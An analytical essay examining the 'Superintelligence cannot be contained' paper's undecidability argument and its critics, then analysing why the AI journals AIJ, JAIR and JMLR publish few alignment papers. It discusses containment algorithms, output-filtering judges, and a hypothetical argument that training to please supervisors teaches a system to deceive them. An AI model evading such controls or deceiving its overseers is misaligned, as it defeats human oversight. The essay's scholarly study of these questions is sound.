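### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's other claim is that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. The authors base this on Rice's theorem, which they state as the rule that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack.

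That statement leaves out the condition that the property must depend only on the language the machine accepts, so that two machines accepting the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Having fewer than 100 states is a non-trivial property of a Turing machine that fails this condition, and it can be checked by counting the states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem correctly, to properties of the accepted language, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

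Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes, not how fast it runs, and superintelligence may not be such a property. If one program answers a question in a second and another gives the same answer after a million years, most people would call only the first one intelligent. The paper could avoid this difficulty by ignoring speed and reusing its own construction. A program that runs T on I and then behaves like a superintelligence would be superintelligent only if T halts.

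Even then, the result would rule out only an algorithm that reads any program's code and always classifies it correctly. By the same theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it correctly identifies prime numbers, but mathematicians can still prove that particular programs do. People could also recognise a superintelligence by its work, without inspecting its code, if it outperformed the leading experts in every field for a year.

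### The response from Cambridge

In February 2021, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which mainly argues that engineers need to predict only the particular programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, researchers have verified that an operating system correctly implements its design.

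Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. A superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one in which any algorithm can be written) and take the whole state of the world as its input. They think machines need this generality to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

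The point about languages is weak, because programmers also write operating systems in Turing-complete languages. What matters is how a program uses the language. The claim that difficult problems require an unverifiable machine is more serious, but the authors do not prove it. CSER's researchers reply that a system could be better than people at every task people routinely face without running arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it that way.

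Today's coding agents, which write programs and then run them, come closer to the paper's assumption than this reply suggests. But they choose programs that should help with a task, and their operators can limit how long each program runs and what it can affect. CSER's researchers accept that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have dangerous unintended consequences. They object only to the claim that safety is mathematically impossible.

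Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard case supports both sides. A "busy beaver" is the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape, among all halting machines with the same number of states. In 2021 researchers had still not managed to analyse about 40 machines with only five states, and Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence would be harder. CSER's researchers had claimed that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but these machines show that even tiny programs can be extremely hard to predict. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by using different methods for different machines, although the general problem remains undecidable.

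The authors do not seem to have answered CSER publicly. The closest thing to a reply dates from when the paper was still a preprint. Motherboard, a technology news site, raised the possibility of making a system behave properly to begin with. Alfonseca had told the site by email that he believed it "would not be feasible to make sure" that a superintelligent AI would never harm people. The theorem does not establish this claim.

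### Building from parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but propose building AI systems only from parts and operations with proven properties. Engineers can combine these in infinitely many ways, and if each operation preserves a property of the parts, every combination has it too.

One useful property is that a program always halts. A standard neural network has this property because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps before producing an output. If its input is L bits long, an engineer could in principle check all 2^L inputs. This is infeasible even for small networks, because there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

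Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output is then acceptable to the judge, however badly the network behaves. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Constrained reinforcement learning leaves the same difficulty to whoever writes the cost function.

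The guarantee can also fail if an engineer puts the network in a loop, as in an agent that acts until it decides its task is complete, because the agent might never finish. The judge also assesses outputs one at a time, so it could approve a hundred crossings of the lawn that together kill the grass. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a safe final state after a fixed number of steps. This ensures that the agent halts, but the judge would have to consider the whole run to catch gradual damage.

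They go too far in claiming that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and does harm if T has finished by then. It halts for every n, but deciding whether any n leads to harm is equivalent to the halting problem. The claim is correct if the input's length is limited. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result much as the JAIR title does. In the preprint, they call decidability a starting point, not a solution.

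The proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. But a single megabit of memory allows more than 10^300,000 states, so checking this way would take far too long to be usable.

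### Blocking whatever the checker cannot verify

A cautious checker could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe and block the program if it found none, so it would always finish. If its definition of harm and its rules of proof were sound, it would never approve a harmful program. It would sometimes block a harmless one, such as a version of HaltHarm in which T runs forever, but nothing useful would be lost in that case.

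This is consistent with the theorem because the checker makes only one kind of mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether machines are harmful, but they do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, and all of the unavoidable errors could be false alarms. Their definition of containment excludes the cautious checker only because it requires the controller to allow every harmless action.

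Rahwan, a co-author, described a practical problem in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. If the containment algorithm did not finish, he said, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. That would be dangerous if the AI were running in the meantime. If the AI had to stay off until the algorithm approved it, a time limit would solve the problem.

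The drawback of a cautious checker is that it would also block useful programs. With current methods, it would probably block every large language model, since nobody can define harm precisely enough to prove that such a model avoids it. This is a serious obstacle to proving that AI systems are safe, but the halting problem contributes little to it compared with the size and opacity of the models and the difficulty of defining harm.

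Developers may also accept less than proof. An opinion piece in Scientific American about a related impossibility argument quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that in the real world there is no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough". The theorem cannot show whether an actual system would be good enough.

### The title, the press and peer review

Much of the exaggeration began with the authors' own institutions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Cebrian and Rahwan worked, issued its press release on 11 January 2021 under the heading that people would be unable to control superintelligent machines. The institute explained in the release that no single algorithm could determine whether an AI would do harm, but it also described control as "fundamentally impossible". IMDEA Networks likewise announced, in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent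 Artificial Intelligence*, that its researcher Antonio Fernández Anta and his colleagues had shown control to be impossible.

The release also credited the team with showing the limits of other methods, such as cutting an AI off from the internet or giving it good goals. The paper discusses these methods mostly by summarising Bostrom's scenarios, and its theorem does not cover them.

Some journalists were more careful than the institutes. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) at least attributed the failure to algorithms. Synced's headline, *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), continued with "New Study Says 'No'". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), treated the research as evidence of a credible future hazard. In November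 2022, the news site Mind Matters (2022) was still quoting a September report with a headline about control being impossible.

JAIR published the paper in a special track on AI and society, after peer review. The referees could check the central proof in a few minutes, and they were right to accept it as valid. The proof was not a new discovery about computation, as CSER's researchers trace its core to Rice's work in 1953, and Motherboard mentions a similar result from 2014 about predicting whether a machine will act morally. Peer review also did not establish that the assumption about superintelligent machines was true, and the referees had no say over the press release. The preprint's incomplete statement of Rice's theorem, a technical mistake, remained in the JAIR article.

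The article is nevertheless more careful than the preprint. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had argued that "such containment" was impossible, which they changed to "total containment" in JAIR. They also added the passage about small error rates, an explicit statement that some programs' halting is predictable, and an explanation that busy beavers of any given size may be decidable, though the algorithm must become more complex as the machines grow. They kept the title. The referees' reports are not public, so it is unclear whether the referees asked for any of these changes or objected to the title.

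## Why the journals stayed marginal to alignment research

Articles like the one on containment are rare in AIJ, JAIR and JMLR. Some alignment researchers blame slow reviewing and referees who do not know alignment research. Those explanations are worth testing only if these journals publish fewer safety papers than expected for their size.

### How many safety papers the journals publish

JMLR (2025) had listed 269 papers for its 2025 volume by 22 January 2026. The final total may be higher, since JMLR did not complete the volume until 2 March. ML Anthology's *JAIR 2025* (2025), an independent index, lists 130 JAIR papers, but it is slightly incomplete, with only 29 of the 30 articles in JAIR's *Vol. 84* (2025).

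The table shows how many titles contain common terms from safety research. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Term in the title | JMLR, 269 papers | JAIR, 130 papers |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "safety" | 0 | 2 |
| "Align" or "alignment", in the safety sense | 0 | 0 |
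| "RLHF" or "human feedback" | 1 | 1 |
| "Red teaming" | 0 | 1 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 1 | 0 |
| "Constrained MDP" or "CMDP" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 (1.1%) | 5 (3.8%) |

Three more titles contain "align" or "alignment" in some other sense. One of them is about the early training of small neural networks.

A title search also misses papers. It doesn't find Grace's survey of AI researchers, which would bring JAIR's total to six, or "Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits", a JMLR paper by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy whose title doesn't mention alignment.

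This comparison uses a small sample of AIJ papers rather than a full-year count. The computer science bibliography dblp lists eleven papers in Volumes 342 (2025), 344 and 345 of *Artificial Intelligence*. None of the titles contains any of the search terms, though one paper is about what makes AI trustworthy. Eleven papers are too few to support a conclusion, because even if one AIJ paper in twenty were about safety, a random sample of eleven would contain none 57% of the time.

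AAAI, which paid JAIR's start-up costs, ran a special track on alignment at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The track published 66 papers in 2025 and 106 in 2026. The 2025 figure alone is about eight times the number of papers that the title search finds in JMLR and JAIR together.

That ratio is rough. Some of the track's papers have little to do with alignment, such as one from 2025 on exam questions written with AI and one from 2026 on Chinese essay writing. But the search terms appear in only 26 of the 66 titles from 2025. They miss "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" and "Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization", both clearly alignment papers. If the search misses the same proportion in the journals, JMLR and JAIR published about 20 safety papers in 2025 rather than eight.

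The journals are also much smaller than the conference. AAAI accepted about 3,000 papers in 2025, about 2% of them in the alignment track, according to unofficial figures in Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*. The eight papers in JMLR and JAIR are also 2% of the 399 papers those journals published. AAAI's true share must be higher, because its other tracks publish safety work too. Even so, the journals' size explains most of the gap in numbers.

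The three journals are therefore marginal in the sense that nearly all alignment papers appear elsewhere, but there is little sign that they neglect the subject more than a large AI conference does. Explanations that apply equally to every branch of machine learning, such as the appeal of conferences, can account for this pattern, so there is less need for explanations specific to alignment.

### A critique from a competitor

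In 2026 a group of researchers announced the *Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal, and criticized existing venues. They said that traditional journals can publish relevant work in fields from mathematics to politics, but often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and the problems that motivate it. They also described journals in general as slow, expensive and conservative.

They also criticize the alternatives. In their view, machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. Online forums are fast but seldom provide deep expert review except for the most popular work.

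The organisers stand to gain from this critique, because authors, editors and donors will be easier to attract if the existing venues look inadequate. They give no figures for the journals' performance and do not single out AIJ, JAIR or JMLR. Their claim that journals are expensive is wrong for two of the three, though their other criticisms are more plausible. They put typical open-access fees at $1,000 to $5,000 a paper, but JAIR and JMLR charge authors nothing.

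### Slow review

The table gives the publication lag of four papers, counted from submission where that date is known and otherwise from the first preprint.

| Paper | Journal | Start | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández's survey of safe reinforcement learning | JMLR | Submitted December 2013 | August 2015 | 20 months |
| "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" | JAIR | Submitted June 2020 | January 2021 | 7 months |
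| "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" | JAIR | Preprint January 2024 | 2025 | 21 months |
| "Discovering agents" | AIJ | Preprint August 2022 | 2023 | 5 to 16 months |

JAIR says it reviews papers within about three months. For special tracks, like the one that included the containment paper, it allows at most two rounds of review. Two three-month rounds plus a month for revision come to seven months, which is about how long the containment paper took. The survey of AI authors took seven times the stated review period, but some of that time may have passed before submission. JAIR's figure also excludes revision time, and it can't be used to estimate review times at JMLR or AIJ.

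Conferences have less of a speed advantage over journals than their reputation suggests. For its 2026 alignment track, AAAI (2025) set a paper deadline of 1 August 2025 and scheduled final decisions for 8 November, 14 weeks later. That is slightly longer than JAIR's stated time for a round of review. A year earlier, AAAI's general timetable had papers due on 15 August 2024, and the track's proceedings (AAAI, 2025) are dated 11 April 2025. That gap of nearly eight months is longer than JAIR took with the containment paper.

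An author who submits to a conference such as AAAI knows when the decision will come, while García and Fernández could not have known in 2013 that they would wait until August 2015. But an author who finishes a paper just after a conference deadline, or whose paper is rejected, has to wait for another conference.

Preprints make most of this delay harmless to readers, who could see Grace's 2023 results 21 months before JAIR published them. The delay made the official version look old, because her team had already run its next survey. But the results of that survey took just as long to appear on the team's own website, with no journal involved.

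The containment paper had an even longer history. Its preprint dates from 2016, at least three years before its submission to JAIR in June 2020. It may have gone to other venues first or been put aside.

The best objection to blaming slow review is that it affects every subject. JMLR still received enough work to publish 269 papers in 2025, even though some submissions would wait a long time. Slowness can explain a shortage of alignment papers in particular only if alignment researchers mind it more than others do. Some probably do, because a 20-month wait takes up a third of the time for someone who expects human-level AI within five years. But that person could also post a preprint on the first day and wait for the review afterward. Slow review is a good reason to think the journal version isn't worth the trouble, but it doesn't prevent anyone from submitting.

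### Referees who do not know the field

AAAI's alignment track gives some support to the complaint about reviewers. In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI asked whether each paper "situate[s] itself within the field of AI Alignment" and deals with earlier approaches, a criterion it did not use in the same form for the main conference. It also appointed separate chairs for the track and didn't allow papers to move between the track and the main conference. AAAI would have had less reason to take these steps if it had thought its ordinary reviewing served alignment papers equally well.

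It may have had other reasons, though. The stated aim was to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions on the same level as work on AI capabilities. A conference could want to raise the subject's standing in this way even if its ordinary reviewers were competent.

Reviewers who don't know the debate about AI risk can let weak papers in as well as turn good ones away. JAIR, for example, published the containment paper under an overstated title that a referee familiar with that debate might have questioned.

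The journals and the alignment field share some people, which counts against this explanation. Sarath Sreedharan, one of the three chairs of AAAI's 2026 alignment track, co-wrote a paper on explanation that dblp lists in *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 340 (2025). AIJ also found reviewers for "Discovering agents", and JAIR found them for both of Grace's survey papers.

A journal editor has more freedom than a conference to find a suitable reviewer. Conferences can recruit reviewers from the authors who submit papers, whereas a journal editor can ask anyone. The *Alignment Journal*'s organisers cite this as an advantage of their own project, but it applies equally to JMLR. It is harder to establish whether editors at the three journals use that freedom for alignment papers, because the published papers are only those that passed review.

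### Conference careers

AI conferences are prestigious, so papers published there help people applying for jobs, and far more people write them than journal articles. Paper Copilot counted nearly 13,000 submissions to AAAI 2025. For 2026, AAAI had to limit each author to ten submissions across the main conference and two special tracks. Many JMLR papers run to 50 pages or more, so few people could write ten in a year.

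Some researchers know the journals well and still send their alignment work to conferences. Stuart Russell published his work on bounded optimality in JAIR and AIJ in the 1990s, but his paper with Andrew Garber and others on whether an AI would let people switch it off appeared in AAAI's 2025 alignment track. ML Anthology lists a JAIR paper from the same year by Shlomo Zilberstein, Saaduddin Mahmud and two colleagues on explaining an agent's decisions, while Zilberstein and Mahmud's method for learning people's preferences appeared in the AAAI track.

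These authors may have avoided the journals because some of their co-authors were early in their careers and needed conference papers, though nothing in the proceedings proves it. Feeling unwelcome is an unlikely reason, since Zilberstein had published on negative side effects in JAIR three years earlier.

Much of today's alignment research grew out of deep learning, where people build careers on conference papers. Other machine learning researchers face the same incentives, but JMLR still fills its volumes, partly because statisticians build their careers on journal articles. A large part of the 2025 volume is statistics and optimisation, with titles such as "Wasserstein F-tests for Frechet regression on Bures-Wasserstein manifolds".

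This explanation fits the numbers best. If conferences attract work on every subject, the journals should be small but have roughly the same share of safety papers as AAAI, and judging by the count, they appear to.

AAAI's track could also have succeeded because it had "alignment" in its name. It grew by about 60% in its second year, and a journal with the same label might have done as well. The *Alignment Journal* will test this. If university researchers who could have published at AAAI send it their best work, the lack of a suitable journal will turn out to have mattered more than career incentives.

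### Posting online instead

People at companies and non-profits don't need publications for tenure, and they can get comments sooner by posting their work online. A journal referee might have raised the same objections to "Discovering agents" as readers of Kenton's forum post did, but only the authors and the editor would have seen them.

Some influential work has never appeared in a journal. In 2010, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky's own institute published his *Timeless Decision Theory*, a long paper on how a rational agent should choose. A formal version would have taken him months of work and brought him few new readers.

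But several of the safety papers in these journals, including Grace's surveys and "Discovering agents", come largely from outside universities. Researchers outside universities also publish at conferences. Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit research group FAR.AI, co-wrote two papers in AAAI's 2025 alignment track and one in the 2026 track. These researchers could have only posted their work online, but they still sought peer review.

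Grace and her co-authors presumably sought journal publication for credibility with people outside the field. The *Alignment Journal*'s organisers observe that public discussion of AI risk favours peer-reviewed research, which helps a survey that sceptics will want to dismiss. Peer review doesn't necessarily bring more attention, since Grace's first survey was already widely discussed as a preprint.

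Experiments and surveys usually reach a formal venue eventually. Philosophical and conceptual papers are more likely to stay on a forum, partly because their authors see no suitable place to send them. Online posting therefore explains the absence of philosophical and conceptual work from the journals better than it explains the absence of experiments and surveys.

### Old subject lists

All three journals are older than alignment as an organised field. The areas listed in JAIR's charter, from multi-agent systems to uncertainty in AI, were all familiar in 1993. The list doesn't mention alignment and, like AIJ's, has no entry for safety. By contrast, AAAI's alignment track let authors choose from keywords that included value alignment, interpretability and superintelligence.

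None of those lists excludes alignment. JAIR's stated scope covers all areas of AI, and JMLR's covers all areas of machine learning. But an author who reads the lists might reasonably conclude that the journals are meant for other work.

The journals can also take up a new subject quickly when someone organises a special track or issue. JAIR has had special tracks on fairness and on AI and COVID-19, a disease unknown until the end of 2019. JMLR announced a special issue on climate change in 2022. A group of editors proposing a special track at JAIR must include at least one current or former associate editor, and JAIR promises a decision within a month. JAIR lists no special track on alignment.

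So the organisers' charge of conservatism is only partly right. JAIR's procedures are open to new subjects, but the journal has not invited work on alignment the way it invited work on COVID-19. Because JAIR does not list the proposals it refuses, it is unclear whether nobody proposed an alignment track or the journal turned one down.

JAIR has kept up with the field better through surveys than through new research. Three of its six safety papers in 2025 were surveys: reviews of red teaming and of training on human feedback, and Grace's survey of researchers. JAIR will stop accepting survey articles on 1 December 2026 while it writes new criteria, and plans to start again in January 2027.

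### Early on safety, late on alignment

A defender of the journals could reject the premise that they were marginal, arguing that they published safety research early and that the alignment field arrived later and borrowed from them. Gordon's paper on verifying agents that learn appeared in JAIR in 2000, Geibel and Wysotzki's on error states in 2005, and García and Fernández's on cautious exploration in 2012. JMLR published a survey of safe reinforcement learning in 2015. All four came before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which refers readers to that survey.

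The journals did publish safety research early, and alignment research owes them a debt. But early safety work also appeared elsewhere. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni presented their call for research on the First Law of Robotics at AAAI's conference. These early papers mostly take the definition of harm as given, so the journals covered one part of safety early but did not move from there to alignment.

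The count depends heavily on whether safe and constrained reinforcement learning is included. Four of the eight papers that the title search finds in 2025 are on this topic, and without them the journals' share falls from 2% to 1%. Excluding such papers only from the journals' count would make the comparison with AAAI unfair, though, because AAAI includes "safety constraints" among its alignment keywords.

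The journals also lost their early lead. They had a respectable position in safety research before the field grew, but most of the growth happened elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues published their model of a robot learning a person's preferences at NeurIPS in 2016, and much of the recent work on constraints has also gone to conferences.

### Papers rejected and papers never submitted

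The explanations differ on whether the missing papers were rejected or never submitted. If referees don't understand alignment, the journals should have rejected many papers on it. If researchers prefer conferences or forums, the journals never received the papers. Outdated subject lists could produce either result, because an editor might reject a paper as out of scope or an author might expect that and not submit it.

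The tables of contents don't show whether the journals received few safety papers or rejected most of them. The title search found five papers in JAIR. The journal may have received only those five, or it may have received fifty and rejected forty-five.

The lengths of the AAAI papers are more informative. The 66 papers in the 2025 alignment track fill 586 pages, or about nine pages each, while the three JMLR papers in the title search have 49, 64 and 76 pages. The AAAI papers were almost certainly written for a conference. A rejected journal article could be cut to nine pages, but it is hard to believe that many of the 66 began that way.

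For work of that kind, the career explanation is the strongest, and slow review also discourages authors from writing a longer version afterwards. The lack of any invitation from the journals probably matters too, since 66 papers appeared when AAAI asked for them. These explanations would hold even if the journals had rejected nothing.

Paper lengths don't show whether the long conceptual papers that exist only online were ever submitted to a journal. Some may have been submitted and rejected, and referees unfamiliar with alignment would do the most harm to papers of this kind. The organisers of the *Alignment Journal* believe that such work lacks suitable reviewers, but they cite no rejected papers. AIJ, JAIR and JMLR could settle the question by publishing how many alignment papers they receive and reject.

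## Whether the journals give theoretical and long safety papers a home

AIJ, JAIR and JMLR don't publish figures on the alignment papers they reject, but their instructions to authors show which papers they would consider. A journal gives a paper a home if it meets five conditions:

1. It has room for the full argument, including every proof.
2. Its editors can find reviewers able to check that argument.
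3. Its scope admits the question.
4. Its readers are likely to use the result.
5. Publication there counts when the author applies for a job or a grant.

A journal is unlikely to accept a paper that is too long, outside its scope or hard to find reviewers for. Readership and career credit determine whether publication is worth more to the author than a preprint. Fees matter less, because authors can avoid them at all three journals.

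### Room for the proofs

None of the three journals has an absolute page limit. In *For Authors*, AIJ advises keeping articles to 20–30 pages because editors struggle to find reviewers for longer ones. JAIR only urges authors to be concise.

JMLR is the strictest of the three journals about length. Under its *Information for Authors*, a paper of more than 35 pages takes longer to review, and the editors may reject it if nobody suitable will handle it. A paper of more than 50 pages also needs a justification in the cover letter, and the editors may reject it without review. Appendices count towards both page counts, including any proofs in them.

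JMLR does make exceptions, since two of its 2025 safety papers are over 60 pages long. Some conferences accept long proofs without promising to check them. The *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory, a specialist conference, set no page limit but warn that reviewers may not read past page 12.

The journals differ most in how they treat extended conference papers. A researcher might have published a theorem in a nine-page conference paper with only a sketch of the proof, and now want to publish the full proof. JMLR gives "adding proofs that were omitted from a conference paper" as an example of too small an extension, although it lets reviewers decide. JAIR invites authors to add proofs and background that did not fit in the conference version. AIJ expects an article to include all relevant proofs and a thorough discussion of related work, and warns that conference papers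 rarely meet this standard without new material. JAIR or AIJ would therefore suit this researcher better, unless there is also a new result to report.

### Finding people to check them

Reviewers are harder to find for a long theoretical paper on alignment, because of both its length and its unusual subject. JMLR's editor-in-chief can also reject a paper because no suitable action editor is available. Authors can reduce that risk, because JMLR asks them to suggest three to five action editors and three to five reviewers.

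Editors have found reviewers for this kind of work. JMLR published Kosoy's paper on imprecise bandits, and AIJ published *Discovering agents*. But acceptance doesn't show that reviewers checked everything. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (AIJ) has a mistake in its insurance example, *Causal Abstraction* (JMLR) has one in its example of the larger number, and the containment paper (JAIR) misstates Rice's theorem. These mistakes are all in examples or side arguments, so the reviewers may have concentrated on the main proofs.

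JAIR's editors reject most submissions without sending them to reviewers. According to JAIR's *transparent publishing* (2026), a paper submitted in 2025 had a 10.6% chance of eventual acceptance, or 56.3% if the editors did not reject it at the outset, so about 19% of submissions got past the editors. These figures cover every subject, and many of the rejected papers may have been weak or far outside the journal's scope.

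JAIR requires authors to name one to three earlier JAIR papers close to their own, which is harder to do for a new subject. It warns that articles with little similarity to its published work have a high chance of rejection without review. An alignment theorist could name the containment paper, or Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality. Someone with a new kind of question may find no close match and have to name a paper with a similar structure instead.

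### Subjects the journals admit

JMLR invites papers that formalise new learning tasks or develop new ways to analyse learning, so a theory of safe learning is within its scope. It also asks theorists to discuss the practical use of their results. This is hard to do for a theorem about machines that do not exist yet, but an author can meet the requirement with a small experiment, such as the travel-agent simulation that Cohen and colleagues ran alongside their theory of imitation.

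AIJ's call for papers includes "ethical AI", which gives authors a place for moral questions, such as how a machine should weigh one person's harm against another's. This matters less for technical work, because a proof that a robot will let people switch it off could go under planning or multi-agent systems, which are also listed. The journal welcomes new ways of looking at AI problems too, but requires authors to show that these are valuable and effective.

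JAIR's special track on AI and Society covers subjects including ethics, philosophy, economics and law. It publishes regular articles, "viewpoints" of up to 2,000 words, pairs of opposing viewpoints, and discussions among several authors. The 22 articles that JAIR lists for the track include the containment paper, Grace's first survey of researchers and the survey by Zhang and Dafoe. Most of the others are about more immediate matters, such as bias in language processing and legal liability.

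The track's editors have included people who know the debate about AI risk well. Stuart Russell used to be its associate editor for long-term societal impact, and Nick Bostrom for philosophy. But the track has made little visible use of its more unusual formats. Three of the 22 titles are labelled "Viewpoint", and none is labelled as a debate or discussion.

### A conference audience for journal papers

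Researchers can also present their journal articles at the AAAI conference, which has run a journal track since 2024, partly for results too long and complex to submit in the usual way. They present a poster, and some also give a talk. AIJ, JAIR and JMLR were among the twelve journals on the track's list for 2026. AIJ and JAIR send their authors a form around the time of acceptance, while JMLR authors have to apply on their own.

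*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a single page in AAAI's proceedings containing the abstract of their AIJ paper. A reprint like this gives authors an audience but not a second paper, so it does little to help a researcher whose future employer counts conference publications. At least one author also has to register for the conference and present the work, so an article that cost nothing to publish can still lead to travel costs.

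AAAI's track for journal articles is better evidence of the journals' standing than their descriptions of themselves as leading publications. AAAI does not review the articles again, because it considers anything these journals accept to meet its own technical standard. However, AAAI is not a neutral judge of JAIR, which it has helped to fund.

Journal papers that extend a conference paper are harder to present at a conference again. AAAI accepts them only if the new contribution is at least as large as it would expect in a regular AAAI paper. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has a similar track for papers from JMLR and four statistics journals but excludes extended conference papers.

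### A journal designed for alignment

The organisers of the Alignment Journal designed it for theoretical and conceptual work. A submission has to make a claim that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Authors may use experiments to support or challenge the claim.

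D'Amour and colleagues argue that models with equal test scores can behave differently outside those tests. Their results on pixelated images depend on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, but their argument would stand even if nobody had ever trained it. The argument therefore passes the deletion test, while a paper that only reported the results would fail.

The theorem about containing a superintelligence also passes the deletion test, because it does not depend on any existing system. But the test only checks whether a claim is general, and a general claim can still mislead. A separate rule on correctness requires authors to state serious caveats prominently, for instance in the abstract. Under that rule, Alfonseca and colleagues would probably have had to say at the start that their argument depends on a machine that will run any program.

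The editors plan to reject benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. A paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time, a stricter condition than being correct and new.

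Each published paper will have a second abstract, written by a reviewer, that explains its strengths, its caveats and who should read it. Authors don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewer cannot agree on the wording. The organisers tried the idea at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. In one example they give, the reviewer warns that the theorems in a paper on decision theory rely on strong assumptions, and that the paper contributes conceptual clarification rather than surprising mathematics.

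The organisers also intend to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 per review, and consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. Older journals would struggle to match that. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 130 articles JAIR published in 2025 would have cost about $390,000, not counting reviews of rejected papers.

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who modelled a robot that learns a person's preferences. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano and Vincent Conitzer, who used to edit JAIR's AI and Society track. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported Grace's surveys, has given more. The company NTT Research provides help in kind. Authors will pay no fees.

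*an alignment journal coming soon*, the launch post (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), gave no opening date, but one of the organisers told a reader that submissions would begin in April at the earliest. When the team later announced the editorial board, it was still accepting papers by invitation only and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The announcement did not mention any published papers. It is unclear whether submissions have opened since or whether the journal has published anything.

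### A 60-page proof about a learning agent

Suppose a researcher proves that an agent able to ask a person for help will make only a limited number of serious mistakes. The paper has 20 pages of explanation and 40 pages of proofs.

JMLR suits this paper best if the result is new, because it publishes learning theory and its readers are the most likely to build on the proof. The author would have to justify the length in the cover letter and explain what the theorem is useful for. The greatest risk is that no editor or reviewers will agree to handle 60 pages. Cutting the paper to 50 pages would remove the need to justify the length, and splitting it into two 30-page papers would avoid both length thresholds if each made sense on its own.

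If the theorem has already appeared at a conference and only the proofs are new, JMLR would probably reject the paper, and JAIR would be the better choice. The proofs should go in the article itself, because JAIR's reviewers do not assess online appendices. JAIR also allows only one resubmission, so an author whose proof has a serious gap gets one chance to repair it. AIJ would consider the paper too, but the paper is at least twice the length AIJ recommends.

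The proof would also fit the Alignment Journal, whose editor Kosoy works on provable guarantees for safe agents. But the organisers adopted JMLR's rule on extended papers, including its sentence about omitted proofs, so a conference paper extended only by adding its proofs would probably not qualify there either.

The Alignment Journal's proposed payments to reviewers also have a weakness for long theoretical papers. In the team's published example schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page outside the appendices. For a 60-page paper with 40 pages of proofs, a standard review would earn $1,300 if the proofs were in the main text but only $500 if they were in an appendix, although checking them would take just as long. The organisers have suggested adjusting the page count for long appendices, which would solve this.

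### A long argument without theorems

Suppose a philosopher argues in a 40-page paper, without experiments or theorems, that training a system to please its supervisors will teach it to deceive them.

JMLR would almost certainly reject a long safety paper that rests on philosophical argument, because the journal requires authors to support their claims with experiments or theoretical analysis. JAIR has the same rule for ordinary articles. Its AI and Society track accepts viewpoints based on principled arguments, but a 2,000-word viewpoint would fit only a small part of the paper. The author could submit the full paper to that track as a regular article, but regular articles must present novel research, and the editors may not count a philosophical argument as research.

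AIJ is the most promising of the three journals because it accepts position papers. The author would still have to show that the argument is useful, perhaps by deriving a test from it that developers could run. A paper that only urged researchers to take deception more seriously would probably be rejected.

The Alignment Journal lists decision theory and moral philosophy among its subjects but rejects position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A philosopher would have a better chance of being published with a claim such as "a system trained in this way will deceive whenever these three conditions hold", because a critic could look for a counterexample.

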